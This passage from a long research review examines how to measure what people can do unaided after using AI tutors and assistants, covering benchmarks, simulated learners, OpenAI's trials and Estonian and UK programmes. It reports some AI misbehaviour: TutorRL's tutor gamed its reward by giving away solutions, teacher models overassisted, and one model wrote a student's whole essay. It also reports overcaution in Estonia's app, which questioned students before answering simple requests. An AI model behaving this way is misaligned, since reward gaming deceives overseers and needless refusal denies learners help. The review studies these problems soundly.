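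A trainee's later performance without the tool should count heavily. A consultant's performance with the tool matters more from day to day, as long as someone occasionally checks that the consultant can still spot the tool's mistakes. The same product could therefore deserve a good rating for consultants and a poor one for trainees. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) tentatively proposes that systems which divide work between people and AI should give people some tasks that would otherwise go to AI. This would be slightly inefficient but would maintain people's skills, and the systems could choose tasks for junior staff that are just beyond their current abilities.

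A hiker with satellite navigation might need to find the way without it on only one walk in several hundred, but a mistake on that walk could be fatal, so an average score is not much use. The hiker needs to be good enough to get down safely, and being better than that adds little. The test should allow a paper map and a compass, since hikers can carry both. Carrying a spare battery may be easier than practicing for months, but it won't help if the hiker drops the device in a river. An evaluation of the device should therefore report whether its regular users can still follow a map, even though they will rarely have to.

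### Loss of competence across a society

A society does not need everyone to keep every skill. Appiah notes that the US Naval Academy brought back basic training in navigating by the stars in case an enemy jams GPS. Most sailors will never need it, but a few who are proficient may be enough for a fleet, because one navigator can guide a whole ship. But if a country's radiology AI failed, a few radiologists who could still read scans alone could not do the whole country's work.

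AI could also fail in many hospitals at once. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* argues that hospitals will tend to adopt whichever system performs best, so many of them may rely on the same one. An incompetent doctor might harm dozens of patients, while a fault in a shared system could affect hundreds of thousands.

The risk that a whole profession will lose a skill strengthens the case for testing unaided performance, but mainly for professional bodies and regulators. A doctor who loses a skill can often turn to a colleague who has kept it, and so has little personal reason to practise. If every doctor does this, eventually no colleague will have the skill. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes much further and presents society-wide deskilling as an existential risk. In its scenario, people hand decisions to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of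 human abilities, until they can no longer decide well for themselves. The paper cites workers who lost job skills to earlier technologies, but losing a trade is very different from losing the ability to make decisions.

Average scores on individual tests can't show how close a society is to losing a skill. Suppose a company's 70 clerks used to find seven out of ten invoice errors and now average five. All of them might find five, or 50 might still find seven while the other 20 find none. In the second case, the company can still send difficult invoices to 50 clerks who are as good as before.

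A drop on one task doesn't show that people have become worse at thinking in general. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) consider the concern about losing particular skills well grounded, but suspect that basic cognitive abilities are more resilient. They note that people who do cognitive training mostly improve only on the tasks they practise, which suggests that the underlying abilities are hard to change. This is not conclusive, since abilities that are hard to improve might still be easy to damage.

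Widespread worry does not establish that a profession is losing its skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. To find out whether they are right, someone would have to test random samples of nurses and doctors, including newly qualified ones, every few years and count how many could still do the work well enough to teach it.

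## Putting unaided performance into benchmarks

Developers compare AI models mainly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. They can usually run a benchmark quickly and repeat it for every new model. A test of users' unaided performance is harder to run quickly and repeat, because it needs people, and someone who has learned the material with one model can't learn it from scratch with the next. Some researchers recruit hundreds of people anyway. Others use simulated learners (language models that stand in for human students) or grade only how the assistant behaves.

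### Benchmarks with human participants

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, studied 118 people who discussed with a model how to solve a problem and then had to carry out the solution alone, so the model could help only through what they had understood from the discussion. People generally did better after working with models that scored higher on ordinary benchmarks, but for some models the results were very different from what their scores would suggest. Ranking models by how well they solve problems is therefore an unreliable guide to how well people will do after working with them. With 118 people and several models, though, some of the exceptions could be chance. The study also tested whether people could use a plan they had just made, which is easier than solving a different problem a week later.

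*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, comes closer to a benchmark that developers could reuse. It tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. Everyone took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. Former exam writers produced new questions, so these could not have been in the models' training data. The tutors had access to each student's mistakes on the first test but not to the second test. The researchers varied which version of the test came first so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for learning.

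Students with AI tutors improved by 6.2 percentage points more than students who watched videos, or between one and two extra questions out of 27. On average, the AI tutors did about as well as human tutors. The difference was −0.6 points (90 percent interval −2.2 to +1.0), well within the equivalence margin of 4.1 points. The quantitative questions also met this standard when analyzed separately, but the verbal questions did not.

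Ranking the 13 AI tutors is much harder. The study has 1,971 conversations with AI tutors, or about 150 per tutor, and students' gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points. With groups of that size, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two tutors only if it were at least about five points. Adjusting for first-test scores would help, but the benefit of AI tutoring over watching videos was only six points. The researchers found that one tutor, which cost 7 cents a session, was equivalent to a human (p = 0.044). But they tested each tutor separately without correcting for the number of tests, so a result that close to the significance threshold is weak evidence about any single tutor.

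### The cost of testing each new model on people

A rough calculation shows how many people a benchmark would need. To compare two equal groups, researchers can use this formula:

> people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. For d = 0.2, the size of the effect in the second fraction experiment, the formula gives 393 people per group. If a fifth of them don't return for a delayed test, the researchers have to recruit 492 per group. Five assistants and a control group would need about 2,950 recruits.

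At the rates Contractor and Reyes paid, participants' pay alone would come to about $120,000. That is little for a company that trains large models but a lot for most university departments.

The figure of 2,950 may also be too low. If researchers correct for comparing five assistants with the control group, they need 584 people per group, or about 4,400 recruits. Comparing the assistants with each other takes even larger groups, because two good assistants may differ by much less than either differs from no assistant. To detect a difference of 0.1, researchers would need 1,570 people per group. If scores on a baseline test correlate at 0.7 with final scores, adjusting for them cuts the required numbers roughly in half.

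Testing each new model requires new participants. Researchers can make this cheaper by keeping one study running, as Northcutt and colleagues did when they added new tutors over two months and kept the numbers balanced. They would still have to recruit control participants throughout, since students who sign up in June may differ from those who sign up in September. They would also have to recruit quickly, since Google went from version 3.5 to version 3.8 of its Gemini Flash model between May and September 2026.

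*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Seventy-seven assessed the quality of the teaching, but only ten directly measured whether people learned, and only one of those tested transfer or delayed retention by the reviewers' criteria. Many of the 88 did not set out to show that anyone had learned, so these figures are not a failure rate, but they do show how much the field relies on substitutes for measuring what people learn.

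### INT-BENCH and the urge to help early

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, built a benchmark called INT-BENCH in which both the teacher and the learner are language models. It works like this:

1. The simulated learner, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tries a problem alone and writes out its reasoning.
2. The teacher model sees this reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece it can wait or send a message, and it can send only one.
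3. If the teacher sends a message, the researchers cut the learner's reasoning off at that point, insert the message and let the learner finish. Another model marks the answer.
4. The learner tries a new problem that needs the same skill.

The researchers ran four teacher models on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teachers stepped in on 90 percent of the problems, after seeing an average of 18 percent of the learner's reasoning. Two of them, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, typically stepped in before they had seen 100 characters, about one sentence. These two stepped in on 98 and 100 percent of the problems that the learner would have solved alone.

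In another condition, the teachers saw the learner's whole attempt and whether the answer was right before deciding whether to help. They helped on 54 percent of problems overall, but on fewer than 3 percent of those the learner had solved. So the models mostly left the learner alone when shown that it had succeeded, but without that information they rarely waited long enough to see whether it would.

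Fifty people recruited online also acted as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. When they saw the reasoning piece by piece, they stepped in 74 percent of the time, on average three quarters of the way through. The models stepped in 94 percent of the time, about a quarter of the way through. The models' messages revealed the full solution in 14 percent of cases, and people's in 5 percent. Early help isn't obviously a mistake on these puzzles, since the learner solved only 14 percent of the full set alone. The interventions on problems the learner would have solved alone are better evidence that the models help too much.

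The messages helped with the problem at hand. About 26 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 5 percent did the opposite. The benefit disappeared on new problems. The table shows the change in the learner's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with trying the new problem without having seen the earlier one.

| What the learner could see | Mathematics | Debugging | Brain teasers |
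|---|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier attempt and whether it was right | −1 | −3 | +3 |
| Its assisted attempt, including the teacher's message | −2 | −4 | +4 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Teo and colleagues suggest that the messages were too specific to the first problem to help with the second.

In INT-BENCH, the learner can still read the teacher's message while solving the new problem, so the help is not fully removed. This is like a student taking a test with the chat open but unable to ask anything new. The lack of improvement is more surprising because the learner still had the advice in front of it.

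But the problem may be the learner rather than the teachers. This small model may be bad at using earlier examples, since seeing its own marked attempt at a similar problem did not help it either. Researchers could rule this out by showing that some kind of teaching, such as messages from expert human teachers, raises the score. Until then, a flat result on new problems is weak evidence of whether a teacher model would help people.

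### Using a learner's later score to train a tutor

Developers can also use such a test to train an assistant. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many responses and gradually shifts towards those that earn a higher score, called the reward. If the reward is the learner's test score after the lesson, the assistant can learn to exploit any flaw in the test.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, ran into this with a method that later became known as TutorRL. A tutor model discussed a mathematics problem with a simulated learner, which then tried the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in view. Judge models also read the conversation and rejected it if the tutor gave away the answer or was unhelpful. The reward was:

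> reward = share of correct attempts − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

The researchers set the size of the penalty, λ. With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5 percent of conversations, and the learner's success rate rose by 36 percentage points. With λ at 1.5, the tutor gave away the solution in 5.4 percent of conversations, but the learner's success rate rose by only 21 points.

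The learner scores higher with the first tutor because the learner can copy its answers. Assisted performance has the same problem, but here the problem also shapes the tutor's behavior. The penalty works against the reward for correct answers, and researchers can't determine from the scores how large the penalty should be.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test instead. Their method, EDUARDO, takes its aim from the old question of how much a tutor should help. It uses 8,671 pairs of mathematics problems. The two problems in a pair have the same solution structure but different numbers or a different story. Training on one pair goes as follows:

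1. Before the lesson, the simulated learner tries the second problem 16 times without help.
2. The tutor and the learner discuss the first problem, with at most 22 messages between them.
3. The researchers replace everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)".
4. The learner tries the second problem 16 more times and can see only its own side of the conversation.

If the learner does better after the lesson, its gain is:

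> gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Suppose the learner gets 4 of 16 attempts right before the lesson and 10 of 16 right afterwards. The gain is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5, so the lesson closed half the gap between the learner's starting score and a perfect one. A rise from 12 to 14 also gives 0.5. Dividing by the gap stops the tutor from scoring higher just because a problem left more room to improve. If the learner's score falls, the gain is the later score minus the earlier one, without the division.

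The tutor receives this gain only if the conversation passes two checks, which the researchers call gates. A judge model must find that everything the tutor stated was correct, and that the tutor did not hand over the solution or leave only a trivial step. If the conversation fails either gate, the tutor gets a fixed penalty however well the learner does. (The reward for a positive gain also shrinks if the tutor writes or reasons at great length.)

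### Why hiding the tutor's words was not enough

The new problem and the hidden messages make a solution to the old problem much less useful. To test whether the gates were still needed, the researchers trained a small version of the tutor without them. It gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations, compared with 31 percent for the version trained with the gates. The learner's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the gates and 0.25 with them.

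If the tutor explains the whole method and the learner repeats it, the learner's restatement is still available during the test, even when the tutor's messages are hidden. Macina and colleagues found that the simulated learner's gain levelled off at about 0.24 whether it had worked the answer out or copied it. Training did not penalize the tutor for giving the solution away, so the tutor kept doing it.

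This comparison used one model size and one training run per version, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But other results also suggest that the simulated gain is a poor way to rank tutors. Every competent tutor produced a gain between 0.19 and 0.29. The TutorRL model gave away the solution in 83 percent of conversations and still produced a gain of 0.13, while the untrained model it was based on did so in 93 percent and produced a gain of 0.14. Much of the improvement apparently comes from the learner's own attempts, whatever the tutor does, so the researchers judge their tutors on other benchmarks.

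Rates of giving away solutions are also hard to compare between papers. The same untrained model gave away 93 percent of solutions here but only 29 percent in the TutorRL paper. The two papers used different judge models and probably different definitions of giving a solution away. A developer who sees only one of these figures could misjudge the model.

EDUARDO did change how its largest tutor taught. Requests that the learner justify a step rose from 9 to 22 percent of the tutor's moves, although the reward did not explicitly include them. Guiding questions rose from 23 to 41 percent, and supplying answers fell from 16 to 2 percent.

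The reward was meant to improve what the learner could do alone, but during training the tutor also stopped asking the learner to work independently altogether. Asking this was the closest the tutor came to fading, the gradual withdrawal of help that Pea regarded as essential to scaffolding. Letting a learner try the next problem alone may slow them down now and help them later, but each training conversation covered only one problem.

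A reward for unaided performance therefore has to cover enough time for good teaching to take effect. Researchers could train the tutor on a series of problems, let it gradually reduce its help, and reward it only for the learner's unaided work on later problems. They would still need to stop the learner from carrying copied solutions into the test.

Delayed tests are difficult with the kind of simulated learner used here, because its internal settings never change and it can keep information only in the conversation. If researchers delete the conversation, the learner is back where it started. If they keep its side, it has a perfect record of everything it wrote. A delayed test would measure nothing new in either case. Researchers could retrain the learner a little after each lesson, but they would have to show that it then forgets in roughly the way people do.

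The gates rest on a different assumption, that handing over a solution is bad teaching. It often is, as the plain chatbot's results in Turkey suggest, but a beginner with no idea how to start may learn more from one complete example than from hints they can't use. In EDUARDO, the researchers set the rule against complete solutions, and the learner's scores provided no evidence for or against it.

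Reinforcement learning can still improve real people's unaided work. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high school trial in which Chung and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the difficulty of students' practice problems, based on their interactions with an AI tutor. These students did better on an unassisted final exam than students who practised in a fixed order. The system learned which problem to set next, which may be easier to get right than learning what a tutor should say.

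### Whether simulated learners behave like students

The simplest way to simulate a learner is to tell a capable model to act like a struggling student, but the model can often still answer correctly. *StudentSim* (2026) describes this as the "competence paradox", in which the model's knowledge and tendency to be helpful override the instruction to act less knowledgeable. Teachers who have tried such simulated learners found them too attentive, too articulate and emotionally flat.

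The results in *HACHIMI-II* (2026) show how much this can distort a test. The researchers divided real students into thirds by accuracy and compared each third with models playing those students. On one set of questions, from the learning platform Eedi, the average accuracy was:

| Students | Real | Role-played | HACHIMI-II's simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 34% | 59% | 42% |
| Middle third | 58% | 59% | 61% |
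| Strongest third | 81% | 59% | 75% |

The role-played students scored the same whether they were supposed to be weak or strong, so a benchmark that used them could not show whether an assistant gives weak students the extra help they need. HACHIMI-II's own simulator, which models learners' behaviour rather than only role-playing them, was much more accurate, although it still overestimated weak students and underestimated strong ones.

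Conversations are harder to imitate than test scores. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict what a student would write next in real online conversations between mathematics tutors and middle-school students. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction to act like a student made the same mistake only 2 percent of the time. Smaller models trained on real conversations did so 5 to 8 percent of the time. The trained models were also better at predicting the type of response, such as giving an answer, but no better at predicting whether an answer would be right.

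Predicting a particular student's next mistake is a demanding standard that even an experienced teacher would often fail to meet. A simulator could miss most individual mistakes and still react to good and bad teaching as students do on average. A benchmark of assistants depends on that reaction, which Adak and colleagues call interventional fidelity. They treat it separately from whether the simulated learner talks like a student or has a realistic level of ability. A simulator that is good enough for ranking questions by difficulty might still be useless for comparing tutors.

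EDUARDO avoids role-play by using a fairly weak model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that makes its own mistakes. This is an improvement because the tutor has to deal with errors the model can't drop. But a small language model fails for different reasons than a twelve-year-old does. Macina and colleagues note that it lacks human working-memory limits, emotions and the misconceptions children have as they develop. It also can't get bored or give up on the last three problems, so it can't reproduce the loss of persistence that may explain part of the results in human experiments.

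### Grading the assistant's behaviour

Other benchmarks leave out the later test and check whether the assistant does things that should help people learn. *HumanAgencyBench* covers six kinds of behaviour that Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) think support people's control over their own lives, including encouraging learning. For each kind, a language model wrote candidate questions from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500.

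In the learning questions, the user usually describes a problem from a course and asks for guidance without the answer. Another model marks the reply, starting from ten points and deducting seven for a complete solution, five for a method that requires no thought from the user, four for asking no guiding questions, and the same or less for other faults. The 20 assistants averaged 30.5 percent, and the best scored 48.3 percent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are little help in choosing an assistant now.

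The test measures instruction-following as well as teaching, because the user has asked not to be told the answer. An assistant could do well here and still give complete solutions to users who don't make that request, which presumably includes most of the people in the fraction experiments. Each test also has only one reply, so it can't show whether the assistant would give in if the user asked again.

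People did not agree well with the automatic marks for encouraging learning. The researchers had 468 online workers mark some of the replies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.29 for encouraging learning, the lowest of the six behaviours. When the researchers read the disagreements, they tended to agree with the model's marks. But even perfect agreement would show only that people and the model identify the same behaviour, not that it helps anyone learn.

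MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents a broader benchmark with longer conversations. It checks for more than 800 good and bad behaviours, and its first release covers ten models. A simulated user talks to the assistant while pursuing a hidden goal designed to bring out a failure, and a judge model then decides whether the behaviour occurred.

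Learning and skill development was the models' weakest area. They showed the desired behaviour in 45.9 percent of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3 percent. In one conversation, a model first asked for a student's own ideas but later supplied the thesis, the outline and the complete essay. A test with only one reply would have missed this change.

These rates don't measure how often assistants do students' work in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make the assistants fail. Experts judged that 71 percent of the conversations they checked put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant. MIT Media Lab acknowledges this, and also describes its measures as behavioural proxies whose connection to real outcomes has yet to be established.

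*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests tutors on seven tasks, such as solving problems, finding a student's mistake and writing the teacher's next reply. To score the replies, the researchers trained a small reward model, a program that gives the better of two texts a higher score. Its training examples ranked guiding questions above replies that revealed part of the solution. On pairs of replies from novice and expert teachers, it scored the expert's reply higher 84 percent of the time.

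MathTutorBench shows clearly that solving and teaching are different skills. A model specialised for mathematics solved 88 percent of the problems, but the reward model scored its replies above a human teacher's only 6 percent of the time. The general relationship between the two skills is less certain. Yao, Zheng and Li's *Beyond Helpfulness* found a correlation of 0.421 between solving and teaching scores across eight models. With so few models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, which includes anything from a moderate negative relationship to a very strong positive one.

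A high teaching score also doesn't mean that students learn more. On tutoring conversations with real students from Eedi, the reward model scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies above the human teacher's about 79 percent of the time, and EDUARDO's largest tutor reached 82 percent. Yet when Northcutt and colleagues tested people, those taught by AI tutors and those taught by human tutors did about equally well. The subjects, teachers and most of the models were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to be careful with claims that an AI tutor teaches better than people because its replies score higher.

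### Evidence that a substitute predicts human results

Researchers can check a substitute for human testing by using it to score a set of assistants, then comparing those scores with the average unaided performance of people randomly assigned to each assistant. A good substitute will rank the assistants in roughly the same order as the human results. The assistants should be ones the developers did not use to build the substitute, and the human test should include new problems and take place after a delay.

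A convincing study would need many assistants and many people. With 12 assistants and a correlation of 0.6, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.87, which is too wide to distinguish a useful substitute from a nearly useless one. Noise in the human results also lowers the correlation. With 150 people per tutor and the spread of gains in StudentBench, each tutor's average has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the tutors' true effects also had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, even a perfect substitute would correlate at only about 0.7 with the measured results.

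Researchers should also change one feature of an assistant and see whether the substitute score and the unaided score move together. A substitute might rank assistants correctly only because newer models are better at everything. A developer could then train a model to score higher on the substitute without helping users. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), researchers first check whether a new prompt changes the help students receive, and then whether that change improves learning.

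Nobody appears to have published this evidence for INT-BENCH, EDUARDO's simulated gain, HumanAgencyBench, ImpactBench or MathTutorBench, and their developers mostly don't claim to have it. Shi and colleagues did something similar for ordinary benchmark scores, with mixed results.

StudentBench has most of what such a study needs. Experts compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, the researchers checked the conversations for six teaching behaviours, and students took tests alone. Anthropic's models did particularly well on the expert comparisons and the teaching behaviours. But among the quarter of students who started with the highest quantitative ability, those tutored by Google's Gemini models made four of the five largest average gains. This only hints that better-looking teaching doesn't always produce more learning, because the subgroup is small and the researchers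 call the finding exploratory. The data are public, so other researchers can test their own substitute measures against them.

An easier first check is to try a substitute on designs that researchers have already tested on people. Fan and Chang's trial of report writing would be a hard test. Students who revised drafts written by AI later wrote better reports alone than students who wrote their own drafts and got AI feedback. A rubric like HumanAgencyBench's would probably have ranked the two designs in the opposite order, because it deducts most when the assistant does the user's work. Engagement would have been a misleading substitute for Ruffle&Riley, a tutoring system in Adak and colleagues' review that made students more engaged but gave them no significant short-term learning advantage over reading.

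For now, the substitutes are most useful for deciding what to test on people. Macina and colleagues suggest this role for MathTutorBench. A developer with 20 versions of a tutor could score them all automatically and run a human study on the best two. But if the automatic score is wrong, the developer will discard good versions without noticing. Including a low-scoring version in the human study would give the developer a chance to detect the error.

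## Putting unaided performance into product evaluations

In most experiments on AI assistants, researchers choose the assistant, set the tasks and decide how long people practise. A company evaluating a released product controls much less, because its users decide what to ask, how long to use it and whether to choose a rival product instead. The company may also replace the underlying model during a school term, so students start a course with one model and finish it with another.

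OpenAI has data that outside researchers rarely get. According to Contractor and Reyes, more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and over a quarter of the messages from college-aged adults, its most active group, are related to learning. OpenAI can analyse those conversations and give different users different versions of a feature. But it can't see how a student does in a supervised exam unless the student or the school shares the score.

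### OpenAI's trial of study mode

ChatGPT's study mode uses hidden instructions that make the model act more like a tutor, guiding practice and checking that the student understands. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. The control group used ordinary web resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with Google's AI summaries turned off. Two other groups used slightly different versions of study mode. Sessions were meant to last 40 minutes.

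In microeconomics, students offered study mode scored about 15 percent higher than the control group, so if the control group averaged 60 out of 100, the study mode group averaged about 69. In neuroscience, students offered study mode also scored higher, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Technical problems affected how long some students studied with study mode, which may explain the weaker result. The microeconomics result could also be partly luck.

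OpenAI doesn't say whether students took the exams without AI, an omission that appears to be common, judging by Cardoso-Silva's figures. The 15 percent is an after-effect if the exams were supervised and excluded AI, but some of it could be an availability effect if students could use ChatGPT during them. OpenAI also doesn't say how long after the study sessions the exams took place, so the result can't be treated as evidence of retention.

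Unlike the Turkish trial, this one had no group using a plain chatbot, which many students would choose instead, so it can't show whether the tutoring instructions helped. Study mode might beat web search because it asks good questions, or because any chatbot explains microeconomics faster than a search engine does.

### What the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite observes

OpenAI concluded from the trial that short studies with a final test miss how learning develops over time. In March 2026, it announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it created with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative to track learners over longer periods. The suite has five parts and can include data from schools.

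| Part | What it does | Does it observe the learner without the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Change how the model teaches | No, they measure nothing |
| Learning interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in conversations and label features such as engagement and error correction | No |
| Learning quality graders | Score whether the learner reached their goal and whether the conversation followed good teaching principles | No |
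| Longitudinal learning graders | Track changes in one learner's conversations, such as in persistence and planning | No |
| Standardised tests | Measure critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access | Possibly, if the assistant is off |
| Data from schools, where available | Add exam scores, classroom observations or attendance | Yes, if the exams exclude AI |

Suppose a student asks for help with quadratic equations every week from February to May. The classifiers would find the relevant parts of each conversation, the quality graders would score them, and the longitudinal graders might find that the student now tries more steps before asking for help. That would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the student can solve an equation alone. If the student stops asking in May, the conversations can't show whether they have mastered the topic, given up or moved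 to another chatbot.

OpenAI's measure of "task persistence" has the same limit. It is meant to capture how far a learner pushes through difficult work, but a grader that reads conversations can observe this only while help is available. A student who is patient with a friendly tutor could still give up quickly without one.

The suite also tracks recall, how accurately learners remember material from earlier conversations. This could become an unaided test if learners couldn't reopen those conversations and the model gave no hints.

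The standardised tests come from outside OpenAI, which is a strength, but students take them through ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not say whether the assistant is off during the tests. They also measure general abilities, so a student could learn much less chemistry than their classmates and still do equally well on a memory test. Exam scores would be the best evidence in the suite, but they are optional.

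OpenAI also wants to use the suite's results to improve its models. A tutor trained on the graders' scores may learn to exploit them, as TutorRL did with its reward. Researchers should therefore keep some unaided outcomes out of training and use them as a check.

Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* noted that OpenAI had published no long-term results with the suite. OpenAI says the suite will soon be available to educators and researchers.

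### Estonia's learning app

The first large study to use the suite is part of AI Leap, a national programme in Estonia. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes a learning app, built with OpenAI and University of Tartu researchers, that runs on ChatGPT but tries to lead students to their own answers. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The programme continually checks the app against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes. Like the benchmarks that grade behaviour, these checks measure how the app teaches but not what students learn.

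In March, OpenAI said that nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 would be involved over several months. Ivo Visak, who heads AI Leap, later put the number for the Tartu study at more than 9,000. About 12,500 students opened accounts, and between 4,000 and 5,700 used the app each month in the spring.

The study has not yet produced results on learning. Visak wrote after the first school year that the usage data gave no grounds for claiming the app had improved learning, and expected the first substantial answers at the end of 2026. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta*, a November report on a meeting of the programme's partners, also has no learning results.

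In the first year, many students found this kind of tutor tiresome. They rated the app 3.07 out of 5, and their most common complaint was that it asked too many questions. When the interviewer in ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential* asked it for the pen names of the Estonian writer Eduard Vilde, it asked why. Visak conceded that the app should sometimes just give the answer. Jaan Aru, who leads the Tartu study, told Kuulutaja that step-by-step guidance supports learning better but that students may not prefer it. In ERR's *TI-hüpe jõuab algaval õppeaastal kutsekoolidesse*, a head teacher says that students looking for quick answers are more likely to choose a free app that provides them.

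Low use will make any benefit hard to detect. If a quarter of the students offered the app use it regularly, and it raises their scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for everyone offered it rises by only 0.05. Even with 4,500 students in each of two groups, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more, unless they also adjusted for earlier scores.

It is also unclear what the app is being compared with. Apolitical describes the study as a randomised trial that uses chat logs, standardised tests and measures of motivation and persistence, but doesn't say what is assigned at random. Every student in the two grades got access in late January 2026, so the researchers may be comparing versions of the app, or encouraging only some students to use it. Many students were already using commercial chatbots. A comparison with those students would help a ministry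 decide whether to fund its own tutor, but it wouldn't show whether students learn more with the tutor than with no AI.

Margit Sutrop, writing about a University of Tartu analysis of the programme's risks, warns that a student may hand in a flawless text without being able to reconstruct its reasoning, justify its claims or apply the knowledge elsewhere. Teachers could test these abilities without AI, for example by taking away the essay on Greek gods and asking the student to defend its main claim or analyse an unfamiliar myth.

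### A company measuring its own product

One objection to the suite is that OpenAI is helping to design the test for its own product. It supplies the model, helped build the Estonian app and works with the university on the measures. This could skew the results even if everyone is honest. A company with millions of conversations will naturally develop measures based on conversations, and a product can score well on those without improving users' unaided work.

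Some evidence counts against a simple charge of bias. OpenAI published the unclear neuroscience result along with the good one, and its *A consequential moment for AI and education* calls research on AI and learning "early and mixed" and acknowledges that AI could shortcut learning. Tartu researchers lead the Estonian study, but a university's involvement doesn't rule out bias if the company can choose the main outcome or delay publishing an unwelcome finding. The objection would be much weaker if the researchers registered an AI-free test as the main outcome before seeing any data and had the right to publish whatever it showed.

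### Better answers with ChatGPT open

The choice of outcome also matters in a trial that OpenAI announced in August 2026. *Better answers, broader thinking* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as an experiment on what students gain from ChatGPT and from training in critical thinking. The trial's paper, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), reports on 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

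The researchers assigned 13 classes to get ChatGPT (running on GPT-4o), a short training game about causes and effects, both, or neither. All the students then had 45 minutes to write up to 180 words of advice on how the university shop could attract more alumni. Master's students rated the advice from 1 to 5.

ChatGPT raised the rating by 0.86 points, from about 2.1 in the control group. The training didn't raise ratings, but trained students more often explained why an idea should work (an effect of about 0.55 standard deviations) and when it might fail (about 0.85). They also suggested a wider variety of ideas, even when they had ChatGPT.

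The students in the ChatGPT groups had it open while they wrote, so the 0.86 points measure its effect on the work they produced with it. OpenAI reports no later test without ChatGPT. In its discussion, OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem, saying that when AI can help produce polished work, the final answer reveals less about what a student understands.

Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people will keep using a skill they have learned even when a capable tool is available. The trial supports this only over a very short period, because the students wrote their advice right after the training. The researchers had also asked the trained students to use what they had learned. With only 13 classes, differences between teachers or classes could also have affected the smaller results.

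If the trial had included a second business case a few weeks later, without ChatGPT, it could have shown whether working with ChatGPT changed how students reasoned alone and whether the training lasted.

### What the British standards require

Governments can also set expectations for products. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges. The department published the guidance in January 2025 and added standards on cognitive development a year later. It expects developers to make every effort to reduce the risk of "cognitive deskilling" and long-term harm to learners' development.

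Most of these standards concern the product's behaviour. By default, it should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with hints or partial steps, ask the learner to contribute, and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. Switching to a mode that gives solutions more freely should take some extra effort or need a teacher's approval. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, such as reviewing material the learner already knows.

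Products should also detect when learners ask the system to do their thinking, and report to teachers how often this happens and how much of the work the system does. The signs include clicking to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box and accepting an automatic completion that fills in most of the answer.

These records could help a teacher notice a problem, but they are a rough guide to learning. A student who pastes in their own notes would count as offloading, while one who retypes a chatbot's answer, as some developers did in Shen and Tamkin's trial, might not.

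The standards do not require developers to test what learners can do without the product. The closest requirement is that developers publish a "child-development impact plan" with design hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. A developer could choose an unaided exam as an outcome measure, or could instead choose the share of conversations that begin with a hint. The department also says that claims about a product's impact need robust and transparent evidence, but it does not specify a test.

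It makes sense to regulate behaviour first because a school can check in an afternoon whether a tutor gives away answers, while an exam study might take a year. But rules about behaviour depend on assumptions about good teaching. The rule against showing complete examples by default could hold back beginners who can't yet make a genuine attempt, and the department could use unaided scores to find out when that happens.

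The department is also working with Oxford researchers on an online guide to the standards. In its *Call for Submissions*, the University of Oxford asks for visual examples of imagined products and interactions. These examples could make the standards easier to follow, but they can't show that following the standards helps anyone learn.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and human agency

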